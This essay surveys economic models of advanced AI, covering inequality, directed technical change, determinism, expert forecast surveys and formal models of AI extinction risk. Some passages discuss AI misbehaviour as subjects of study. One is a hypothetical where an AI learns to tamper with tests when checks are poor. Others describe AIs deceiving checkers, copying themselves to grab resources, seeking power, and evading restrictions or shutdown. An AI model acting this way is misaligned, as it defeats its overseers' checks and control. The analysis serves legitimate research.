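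To conclude that inequality would keep growing, they also assume that private property survives, that governments don't redistribute much, and that no wars or reckless heirs break up the largest fortunes. Under those assumptions, if everyone saved the same share of income and earned the same return, inequality would level off, though at an extreme level. They suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person gets everything. The coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42, and the highest ever recorded for any country is 0.63.

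Inequality keeps growing only if the rich save a larger share of their income or earn higher returns. Suppose a rich family earns 20% a year on its wealth and saves 80% of that income, while a poorer family earns 15% and saves half. Their wealth grows by 16% and 7.5% a year, so the ratio between their fortunes increases about 45-fold over 50 years. If both families had the same returns and saving rate, the ratio would stay constant.

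Trammell and Patel have some evidence that returns will differ. The fastest-growing firms are often private, and only founders, early employees and large investors can buy into them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel admit that AI could reverse this trend by making private firms easier to value or by pooling small savings.

They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing machines for underemployed workers to use, and that would no longer help if machines didn't need workers.

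Albrecht accepts that easier substitution would raise capital's share of income, but says the share need not approach 100%. For that, capital would have to grow faster than labour forever, so it must always earn enough to cover depreciation and persuade people to save. Suppose machines earn 40% a year and lose 30% of their value, and savers want a 4% return. Savers are left with 10%, so they keep investing. If faster progress makes machines obsolete sooner and the loss rises to 37%, savers are left with 3% and stop adding to the stock. Capital's share might then settle at 60% or 70%.

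Albrecht also claims, too strongly, that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for people. In Restrepo's model, computers can replace people at every task, but people still earn something because their work saves computing power that has other uses. Their share of income shrinks towards zero because computing power keeps growing while the supply of human labour doesn't.

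The two sides also disagree about policy. Trammell and Patel say that a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They think full automation would make redistribution easier because governments would no longer need to reward hard work, but harder because owners could build robot factories in whichever country taxed them least. Albrecht replies that a tax on capital hurts workers as long as they need machines to be productive. Both can be right, since Albrecht is describing the years before full automation, while Trammell and Patel are describing the years after it.

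Smith worries that AIs may demand to own the machines, in which case the profits wouldn't go to people. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that owning capital probably wouldn't keep people in charge, even if the law still favored them. Europe's aristocrats controlled the political system before the Industrial Revolution and had wealth to invest in factories and railways, but they still lost relative power to people who had started with much less.

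## What if technology, preferences and institutions are not fixed?

Every economic model of AI holds some things fixed, such as what machines can do, what people want and who owns what. Critics object that advanced AI might change all of them. A forecaster in 1750 who assumed that Europe's aristocrats would keep their power would have misjudged the next 150 years in a similar way.

### Inventors respond to prices

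Even technology is not fixed, because people decide what to invent, and wages, prices and laws influence their decisions. Economists call this *directed technical change*. In the standard model, from Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002), companies can develop tools for skilled or for unskilled workers. When skilled workers are scarce, the things they make are expensive, which makes better tools for them more valuable, but those tools also have fewer buyers. The number of buyers has the stronger effect when the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of workers is above 1.

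Suppose the elasticity is 2.5 and the number of skilled workers per unskilled worker doubles. If the tools stay the same, skilled workers' pay falls by 24% relative to unskilled workers' pay. In the simplest version of the model, relative pay ends up 41% above where it started once inventors have responded. With an elasticity of 1.5, it falls by 37% at first and ends up 29% below where it started. Someone who treated technology as fixed would get the direction of the eventual change wrong in the first case and overstate the fall in the second.

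American graduates' pay advantage fell in the 1970s, when their numbers surged, and then rose sharply in the 1980s. One possible explanation, based on Acemoglu's model, is that the surge led companies to develop computers and other tools for graduates. The timing fits, but computers might have arrived anyway, and the declining influence of trade unions may also have widened the pay gap.

The same reasoning applies to whether companies build AI that replaces workers or AI that helps them. Suppose a worker costs an employer $40,000 in pay and $10,000 in payroll tax, while a machine that does the same work costs $45,000 and is untaxed. The employer buys the machine, and inventors see a market for more machines like it. Without the tax, the employer would keep the worker, and inventors would have less reason to work on a replacement.

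### Is the future of AI already written?

Some people think such choices hardly matter in the long run. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical limits and economic incentives have more or less fixed which technologies humanity will develop, and in what order. They conclude that people can hasten or delay full automation but can't avoid it. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs. Their view is a strong form of *technological determinism*, the view that technology largely follows its own course and shapes society.

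Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for two rival inventors of the telephone went to the patent office on the same day. These cases are good evidence that no single inventor matters much, but weaker evidence that societies have no choice, because Hall and Héroult knew the same chemistry and lived in economies where people wanted cheap aluminium for the same reasons.

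Barnett and colleagues also point out that isolated civilizations invented similar things, such as irrigation and writing. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, although even people without horses can push a cart.

People have restrained some technologies, such as nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues say this was possible only because coal and gas were good substitutes, and that nobody can hold back a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, as nuclear weapons did. Drago's best answer is that solar and wind power weren't good substitutes for coal until governments and investors had paid for years to improve them, so whether a substitute exists is partly a choice. AI that helps people do their jobs might likewise become able to compete with AI that replaces them. Drago thinks developers need to work on it now, while most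 people still have wages to spend on it.

Drago also says that Mechanize wouldn't need to recruit engineers if its success were inevitable. This argument is weaker, because the company says it wants to make automation come sooner.

Even if an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about may matter. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from someone who accepts a good deal of determinism, compares how countries left the British Empire. Britain was bound to lose it eventually, but Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Delay can also matter, for example by allowing time for the extra safety research that Amodei wants.

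The case for inevitability depends heavily on what rivals would do. Barnett and colleagues say that a country that refused AI would quickly fall far behind, which assumes that other countries would adopt it. Allan Dafoe, who directs safety and governance work at Google DeepMind, makes a more careful version of the argument. He told 80,000 Hours that technology only opens a door, and "it’s military economic competition that forces us through". If one group adopts something that gives it an advantage, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Japan, for example, kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries and had no modern navy, but it began building one within a few years of American warships arriving in 1853.

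Dafoe thinks that people who study history up close are right to see choices, such as those between rival designs for early bicycles. Over long periods, competition removes many of the choices that leave a group weaker, but the intensity of competition varies. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders do more to speed up technology adoption when their country is more exposed to attack or coercion. If so, an agreement that made countries less afraid of one another would reduce the pressure to adopt AI.

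The distinction between technology and outcomes still holds, but what a model can take as given depends on the question and the time span. A city setting next year's taxi fares can treat the cost of a driverless car as fixed, but a large country planning for the next 20 years can't, because its taxes and road rules will influence which cars companies develop. Similarly, a small AI company deciding whether to pause can take its rivals' technology as given, but governments negotiating a pause for everyone can't. Acemoglu's model also takes some things as given, including how much progress a certain amount of research brings in each direction. Some limits hold over any time span. For example, no change in prices would let a gunpowder rocket of reasonable size escape Earth's gravity.

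### Assumptions too basic to write down

In February 2026 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit published *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, which argues that advanced AI may break assumptions so basic that economists rarely state them.

One assumption is that people's preferences are fairly stable and serve their own interests. Kulveit compares people living among much more capable AIs to a five-year-old living with her parents, who can change what she wants by persuading her, showing her new things or bringing her up in their religion. Suppose a man values an evening with friends at 10 and an evening with an AI companion at 4. After months of skilful persuasion by the companion, he values them at 3 and 12, so he stays at home with the companion. By his old preferences he has lost 6, and by his new ones he has gained 9. Economists usually judge an outcome by how well it satisfies people's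 preferences, but this method doesn't help when the outcome includes a change in those preferences.

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) examines how advanced AI affects the *second welfare theorem*, a central result of economics. The theorem says that, under certain conditions, a government can bring about any efficient outcome by redistributing property and leaving the rest to markets. Perrier shows that a version of the theorem can still hold with advanced AI, but only under extra conditions. For example, nobody may manipulate other people's preferences in ways that affect the outcome, and institutions must be able to check what the AIs are doing.

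Another common assumption is that property is secure. Kulveit points out that ownership often amounts to a row in a database, which has value only while a state is able and willing to enforce it.

Models also assume that we can count the people or firms in them. Suppose a rule divides 100 units of computing power equally among ten users, one of them an AI, so each gets 10. If the AI makes 90 copies of itself, there are 100 users and each gets 1 unit, so the AI and its copies get 91 units between them. The rule therefore has to define what counts as one user.

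Finally, most models assume that only humans consume. An AI that owned capital might spend its income on its own projects, and people would get nothing from that spending.

Economists can respond by changing their list of primitives. Piccione and Rubinstein did this for property, taking strength as given and deriving who ends up owning what. A commenter on Kulveit's essay asks which conclusions fail when the assumptions do, and says that forecasts of explosive growth seem to survive. The challenge is fair, because if machines produce enough to increase their own number by 15% a year, growth is the same whether people or AIs decide to reinvest the output. But who decides greatly affects whether people ever receive any of it, so Kulveit's objections matter most for forecasts about who will benefit.

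### Do ten likely assumptions make an unlikely model?

Kulveit also supposes that an analysis takes the usual view on ten matters, any of which could overturn its result, and that each usual view has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, so the analysis holds in only about 0.6% of possible worlds.

Multiplying the chances treats the assumptions as independent, so that learning one is true wouldn't change the chances of the others. That seems unlikely. If people keep firm control of AI, property law will probably survive, fewer AIs will own capital, and people's preferences will be better protected. Suppose there is an even chance that people keep control. If they do, each assumption is 95% likely to hold, and if they don't, each is 25% likely. Each assumption still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about 30%, compared with about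 0.6% if they were independent.

Kulveit points out that assumptions can also conflict. An economist might assume both that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable and that anyone can buy as many AIs as they like, even though abundant AIs would drive down wages for that work. If two assumptions can't both be true, the analysis doesn't apply to any possible world. Ten assumptions that are each 60% likely can therefore have any joint probability from 0% to 60%, depending on how they are related.

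How we count the assumptions also matters. A commenter thought that most objections to Trammell and Patel's paper came down to two: AI might not be aligned with human interests, and law and markets might break down. If two independent assumptions each have a 60% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is 36%. The reply was that this leaves out cases where nothing goes wrong in the usual sense. For example, a rich donor might set up a foundation, run by AIs, to make scientific progress and reinvest everything it earns. The AIs would be doing exactly what the donor asked, but no human would receive the income. Even when an analysis fails, its conclusion may be true for some other reason.

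### Does studying economics make it harder to think about AI?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts some of the blame on how economists learn their subject. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, makes four complaints:

- Students learn to divide inputs into labour and capital, but an AI able to found companies and learn new trades would be manufactured like a machine and behave like a worker.
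- They learn to expect that markets will settle down.
- They learn to measure change by GDP, which may hardly register a new technology that is cheap, especially if regulation keeps other things expensive.
- They learn that trading is better than living in isolation, and forget that killing people and taking their property may pay even better.

Some economists in the comments agree. One says their training leads them to see capital only as something that makes workers more productive. Another commenter points out that Tyler Cowen, one of the economists Byrnes criticizes, had described AI as partly like extra labour, partly like extra capital and partly like higher productivity, and expects that an AI that transformed many industries would show up in real GDP. A third says that economists, like most academics, mostly doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the next decade or so, and that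 a growing number study what would happen if it did. Byrnes answers that doubting the date is fine, and that the complaint is about economists who have never considered the possibility.

Byrnes's evidence comes from conversations and published remarks, and it does not compare economists with similar people who studied something else. Byrnes agrees that many computer scientists and neuroscientists make the same mistake, so economics courses may not be the cause. The complaint about trade is a fair criticism of introductory courses, but economists have also written about theft and conquest. The complaint about labour and capital is the strongest, because wage forecasts depend on how quickly people can make more of whatever does the work.

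### Where an AI's aims come from

Models of conflict between people and AI usually give the AI a fixed aim. Thompson's AI wants zinc, and the AI in *A Basic Economics-Style Model* wants more of everything. But developers shape an AI's aims through training, often without knowing exactly which aims they have produced, and companies keep the versions that customers buy. A model that treats these aims as fixed leaves out the question of *alignment*, which is how to build AIs whose aims fit with people's.

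Suppose a company trains an AI to write programs and rewards it whenever its work passes a set of checks. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time. Cheating, such as by tampering with the checks, succeeds 80% of the time if the checks are poor and 30% of the time if they are good. Training tends to strengthen whatever earns more reward, which is cheating if the checks are poor and honesty if they are good. Good checks take time to build, and a company racing its competitors may settle for poor ones. The AI's honesty would then depend partly on competition, and a model that treated the AI's aims as fixed would underestimate the danger of racing.

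Buyers also affect which aims spread. Like the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model, they may be unable to tell which machines to avoid.

The remedy is to build a model that takes as given how training shapes an AI's aims and what good checks cost, and use it to work out which aims companies will end up producing. Perrier takes a step in this direction by treating preferences as the product of an agent's history, including its training. But nobody knows well how training shapes aims. The percentages in the example are invented, and an AI that passes good checks honestly might still behave differently where there are no checks.

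An AI may not have one consistent set of aims. Suppose it recommends a cheap drug when a patient asks and an expensive one when a hospital asks. Perrier notes that an economist can usually describe such choices as a single set of preferences that depend on the context. But if someone can control the context, they can change which preferences apply, so those preferences aren't a stable basis for predicting or judging an outcome.

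### When change outruns adjustment

Byrnes argues that a market for AIs able to do any job could have no equilibrium. In the long run, more workers don't lower wages, because people keep finding new things for workers to do. Making more of a product lowers its cost, because producers gain experience. Such an AI would be both a worker and a product, so having more of them would create more uses for them and make them cheaper to build, and their numbers would keep growing.

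A commenter replies that supply can equal demand at one price today and at another tomorrow. Computing power has become cheaper for decades, and buyers and sellers have kept trading. Byrnes's argument therefore gives a reason to expect continued growth, but it doesn't show that the market can't be in equilibrium at each moment. How long the growth could last depends largely on technology. Byrnes doubts that shortages would stop it for long, since the human brain shows that a thinking machine doesn't need rare materials. The commenter expects delays, because redesigning chip production involves many steps that must happen in sequence.

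A more serious problem is that people take time to adjust. Suppose a trade employs 100,000 people, and AI reduces the number it needs by 10,000 a year. Each year, half of the workers it no longer needs find other work, which leaves 5,000 surplus workers after one year and 7,500 after two. The surplus then levels off just below 10,000, so a model that assumes everyone has already moved is wrong by about one year's change. But if the reduction doubles each year, from 10,000 to 20,000 to 40,000, there are about 26,000 surplus workers after three years, and the number is still growing.

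Perrier describes AIs that plan, negotiate and make commitments faster than governments and other institutions can respond. If property or power changes hands permanently before they do, the economy may never reach the equilibrium that a model calculated from the starting position.

Economists can deal with part of this problem by taking the speed of adjustment as given and working out what happens year by year. It is harder to model people who have no experience to guide them. Because of the Lucas critique, economists can't simply extrapolate from people's old habits, so they usually assume that people roughly foresee what is coming. A government that misjudged a powerful AI might not be able to learn from its mistake and try again, as drivers in Braess's example can by taking another road the next day.

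### Choosing a model for its conclusion

When technology, preferences and institutions can all vary, a modeller has many more assumptions to choose from, so it is easier to find a set that gives the desired answer. The finance professor Paul Pfleiderer calls this *theoretical cherry-picking* in *Chameleons* (2014). Just as a researcher can cherry-pick data by leaving out the cases that don't fit, a theorist can start from the conclusion and look for assumptions that imply it, without making a mathematical error.

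In the race game between two countries, someone can set the expected loss from a disaster at 0.5 to show that racing is unavoidable, or at 3 to show that an agreement could hold without penalties.

Pfleiderer calls a model a *chameleon* when its supporters use it to draw conclusions about the real world, but say it was only a theoretical exercise when critics attack its assumptions. One of Pfleiderer's examples is a model in which banks do best by relying very heavily on borrowed money, a result that depends on banks being able to remove the risk from their investments. Kulveit sees the same pattern in work on AI, where a paper's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but summaries and social media posts repeat the conclusions without the assumptions.

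The economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a model by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. That test is little help with a forecast for 2040, because nobody can check the forecast yet. Pfleiderer wants people to compare a model's assumptions with what they already know about the world before they apply its conclusions. This comparison can rule out some models of advanced AI, but much of what people know comes from a world without advanced AI.

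Agreement among published models isn't strong evidence either. An economist who commented on Kulveit's essay says reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions, and papers that make small changes to established models are much easier to publish. So an assumption may appear in most papers on AI because it is familiar.

Listing the assumptions separately from the results gives some protection against cherry-picking. Readers of the race game can see that somebody chose 0.5 and that the conclusion changes at 1, so they can ask for evidence about whether the true figure is above or below 1. A writer who says only that nobody can stop the race gives them no number to question. But the list covers only the published model, and readers can't see how many others the author tried first.

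## Do experts disagree about the technology or about what follows from it?

Forecasters who disagree about AI's effects on the economy may be making different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Shenk contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which the economy grows by up to 18% a year. Tom Cunningham (2025), an economist who studies AI, points out that Acemoglu, like most academic forecasters, in effect assumes AI won't get any better. Korinek assumes it will eventually do everything. So the two could agree about economics and still give very different forecasts.

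Cunningham concluded that in most of the debate, "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) quote this sentence in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* but reach the opposite conclusion based on a survey. Other accounts don't separate the two kinds of disagreement. Tawil, in *The AI Labor Debate*, reduces the argument about jobs to two core disputes, but the first combines the pace of AI progress, which is mostly about technology, with barriers to adoption, which are mostly about people.

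### Holding the technology fixed

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished it were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers to correct for this made little difference.

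Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

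An ability counted only if a machine could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do it today. The survey also told respondents that regulation or social norms might delay adoption. Each scenario therefore described only what machines could do, and respondents had to work out what people would do with the machines.

Respondents first estimated how likely it was that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for 2030. The economists' averages were 39% for slow, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid. Respondents then forecast growth, employment and other outcomes, both on their overall view of the future and supposing each scenario came true. The second kind, a *conditional forecast*, resembles comparative statics, except that the respondent estimates the new outcome by judgement instead of solving a model.

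These are the median forecasts for annual growth and for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which is now about 62%:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030, overall view | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth to 2030, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Growth to 2050, overall view | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
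| Growth to 2050, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Participation in 2030, overall view | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% |
| Participation in 2030, rapid scenario | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Participation in 2050, overall view | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

The growth figures are averages over the five years before each date. Even if machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth only one percentage point higher around 2050. That would still make the economy 25% larger by then. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labor force participation under rapid progress, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

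*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, lists the economists' reasons for expecting so little. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, the population is ageing, trade wars may continue, and power stations and data centres take years to build. These reasons are mostly about how quickly an economy can absorb new machines rather than what the machines can do.

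### Why do Ana and Ben disagree?

Suppose Ana expects the economy to grow by 5% and Ben expects 3%. Here are two of the many ways they could have arrived at those numbers.

In the first version, Ana and Ben both expect 6% growth if AI progress is fast and 2% if it is slow, but Ana gives fast progress a 75% chance and Ben gives it 25%. In the second, both give fast progress a 50% chance and expect 2% growth if progress is slow, but Ana expects 8% growth if it is fast and Ben expects 4%. In both versions, each of them thinks growth could turn out one point above or below these figures, with equal chances.

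*Variance* measures how spread out a set of possible outcomes is, by averaging their squared distances from the mean. The mean is 4% in both versions if we give Ana and Ben equal weight.

In the first version, the total variance is 5. Ana and Ben's uncertainty about growth within each scenario adds 1² = 1. They agree about growth within each scenario, so disagreement there adds nothing. The difference between the scenarios adds 2² = 4, because the scenarios are equally likely on average and each is 2 points from the mean. Of this 4, 1 comes from disagreement about the chances of fast progress, since Ana's 5% and Ben's 3% are each one point from the mean. The other 3 comes from each person's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

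In the second version, uncertainty within each scenario again adds 1. If progress is fast, Ana's 8% and Ben's 4% are each 2 points from their average of 6%, which gives 2² = 4. Fast progress has a 50% chance, so this disagreement adds half of that, or 2. The gap between the scenarios again adds 4, but none of that comes from disagreement, because Ana and Ben agree on how likely fast progress is. The total is 7.

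Karger and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030:

| Source of variance | Ana and Ben disagree about the technology | Ana and Ben disagree about its effects | Surveyed economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 20% | 14% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0% | 29% | 16.1% |
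| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 60% | 57% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 20% | 0% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. About 98% of the variance from disagreement (16.1 out of 16.4) concerns what would follow from a given level of AI, so the economists resemble the second Ana and Ben, as do the AI experts. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects makes up 40% of the variance among economists and 62% among AI experts. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are makes up less than 1% in both groups.

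### How much does the split prove?

Disagreement about the technology explains so little of the disagreement about growth partly because economists expect the technology to have little effect on growth. The published variances imply that they expect growth to 2030 to be about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two combined. A quarter of the economists give the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter give it 20% or more. Moving from 6.7% to 20% would therefore raise an economist's growth forecast by about 0.13 points. If economists expected rapid progress to add 20 points to growth, the same move would raise the forecast by 2.7 points.

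Cunningham could still be right about the most extreme forecasts, because Karger and colleagues concede that their sample and scenarios may miss people in the AI industry who expect much more capable machines than the rapid scenario describes.

The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall view. Suppose two economists both give the rapid scenario a 10% chance, but one gives slow 17% and moderate 73%, while the other gives them 60% and 30%. If both use the median growth forecasts of 2.0% for slow and 2.6% for moderate, their forecasts for the combined scenario would differ by about 0.3 percentage points. This difference comes from a disagreement about technology, but the calculation counts it as a disagreement about effects. It probably isn't the main explanation, since the economists' forecasts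 within a scenario typically differ from their average by about 0.6 points.

The figures for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but leave the next 20 years open. Two people who both imagine the rapid scenario may expect very different machines by 2050, and this disagreement about the technology also looks like disagreement about effects.

Respondents may also have pictured different machines in 2030. Their written explanations suggest that those who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the problem was small. It is a good reason to doubt that confusion created false disagreement. But if many respondents imagined weaker robots, their growth forecasts would be too low for the scenario as written, because they would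 be assuming that physical work remained a bottleneck, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

Some experts may not have pictured the rapid scenario in any detail. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits to working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. Cunningham now thinks "things would go bananas" if they could.

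The survey also displayed historical data prominently, and respondents may have kept their answers too close to it. Researchers could test this by hiding the data from half of the respondents. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the agreement around 2.5% growth comes from respondents having seen the same data.

### Disagreement about catastrophe

The survey was about the American economy, and experts might disagree about human extinction for other reasons. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The results appeared in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters,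 put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after weeks of reading and discussion.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Although this question is about technology, they expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 points by only about one. The groups expected fairly similar things up to 2030 and differed mainly about what would come later.

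The two groups were closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So part of their disagreement about 2100 was probably about timing. But the researchers didn't ask both groups to assume that the same machines existed at the same date, so the study, unlike the later survey, can't separate disagreement about the technology from disagreement about its effects.

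### After February 2026

Beliefs about the technology may have changed since the economic survey began. In February 2026, a separate panel answered a shorter version of it. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey. Yet the economists' median forecast for growth to 2030 in that scenario was 3.0%, slightly below the original 3.3%. The two groups were different people, so these differences don't show that anyone changed their mind. The panel also included computer scientists, whose median growth forecast for the same scenario was 5.0%.

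The panel's later answers appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that would take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model from Anthropic had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

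Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to give the rapid scenario more than the 14% that economists gave it, but it isn't evidence about how much growth would follow if that scenario came true. Economists would become less certain about growth if they came to expect rapid progress. Their growth forecasts to 2030 have a standard deviation of 2.0 points in the rapid scenario and 1.4 in the other two combined.

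Outcomes may be harder to predict than technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions about AI, and finds that the technical ones held up while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is a single set of predictions, but the failures were all about outcomes, which is also where the surveyed economists disagree.

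AI may soon help with such conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional forecasts as an open challenge. They are also harder to score, since only one scenario can come true. If AI progress is moderate, nobody will learn whether 3.3% was a good forecast of growth under rapid progress.

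## How can an argument about AI futures be stated and checked?

On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, Tyler Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world. After 20 years of discussion, he said, "there isn't a single model done." People who worry about Covid or climate change publish models, and others can inspect the assumptions and test them against data. Cowen wanted people who worry about AI to do the same.

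*Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post that quotes the interview, drew several replies. One reader had built a simple simulation in which AIs become better aligned until they get better at deceiving people than people are at checking them. Cowen agreed with its maker that it was cool but not evidence. Another reader said a model already existed, in a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. A third thought any model would be a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows which technologies AI will make possible or what it would want.

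The third reply is a good objection to using a model for forecasts, since invented numbers can look precise. It is a weaker objection to using a model, such as the race game, to find out what a conclusion depends on. Some questions also don't suit a formula. Physicists can calculate how a bomb would work, but officials who need to judge whether a government will decide to build one ask people who know the country.

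### Chains, maps and games

Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AIs that plan strategically and have advanced skills, at an affordable cost | 65% | Technology |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Preferences and institutions |
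| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | Technology |
| Some misaligned AIs seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Outcome |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Outcome |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Value judgement |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

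Anyone can check the arithmetic of such a chain. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on turning arguments about AI into diagrams, lists other probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. It gives their product as 5%, but they multiply to 6.4%.

It is harder to see how people respond to one another. Carlsmith's percentages allow for responses only within each estimate, so the Lucas critique applies to them as it does to equations, and anyone who changes one number and keeps the rest can be misled. Suppose a new safety method halves the third probability to 20%. If nothing else changes, the risk falls to 2.6%. But companies that feel safer may release their AIs more widely and check them less. If the fourth probability then rises to 90% and the fifth to 60%, the risk is 5.3%, slightly higher than before.

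The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project drew such arguments as causal maps, with arrows from causes to effects, and included Carlsmith's model as one part. The thesis recommends a similar tool, the *Bayesian network*, which gives the probability of each event for every combination of its direct causes. For example, suppose there is an even chance that competition between companies is fierce. If it is, there is a 60% chance that the first powerful AIs are misaligned and an 80% chance that companies release them anyway. If competition is mild, both chances are 20%. Misaligned AIs are then released with probability 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 26%. A two-step chain, with a 40% chance of misalignment and a 65% chance that misaligned AIs are released, gives the same answer. But only the network lets us calculate that an agreement that made competition mild would cut the risk to 4%.

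The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, but competition between companies does, because each company's speed depends on the other's. The person building the network can split time into steps, so that one company's speed this month affects its rival's next month, or solve the race as a game and enter the result in the network. Solving a game derives the choices that the chain and the network take as given. But the payoffs are often invented, and a game small enough to solve leaves out most of what Carlsmith covers.

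One commenter on Cowen's challenge objected that Carlsmith's argument needs every premise to hold. Multiplying the premises' probabilities therefore gives the probability of one route to catastrophe. Someone who rejects a premise has reason to think catastrophe won't happen that way, but not that AI is safe.

### What a model has to contain

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a model would need to test one common argument for extinction. They start with an example in which Alice has aimed a rocket at the Moon and Bob says it will miss because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't test Bob's argument, however accurate it is otherwise. A crude model might be enough if it includes the Moon's motion, the Moon's size and the rocket's speed.

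The paper examines the hypothesis that almost any goal we could write down would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. It takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The argument for it has four premises: we can't specify exactly what we value, an AI with a slightly wrong goal would gain by taking the world apart for resources, people need that world to live in, and a powerful enough AI could find a way around restrictions.

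To test this argument, they say, a model must meet five conditions:

- The things people care about must be built from simpler parts. If the AI has two buttons marked "help" and "harm", the modeller has assumed away the difficulty of defining harm.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The AI must have some way around restrictions, such as persuading others to act for it, copying itself, breaking the restriction or doing something its designers didn't foresee.
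- The modeller must have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. Chess is a good model of chess but a poor one of medieval war.

To prove anything with the model, experts must also be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for some kinds of poker but not for the real world, and each of the other conditions makes it harder. Experiments might require building the dangerous AI, so they can't easily replace a proof. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that if the danger is real, scientists may be unable to detect it with current methods.

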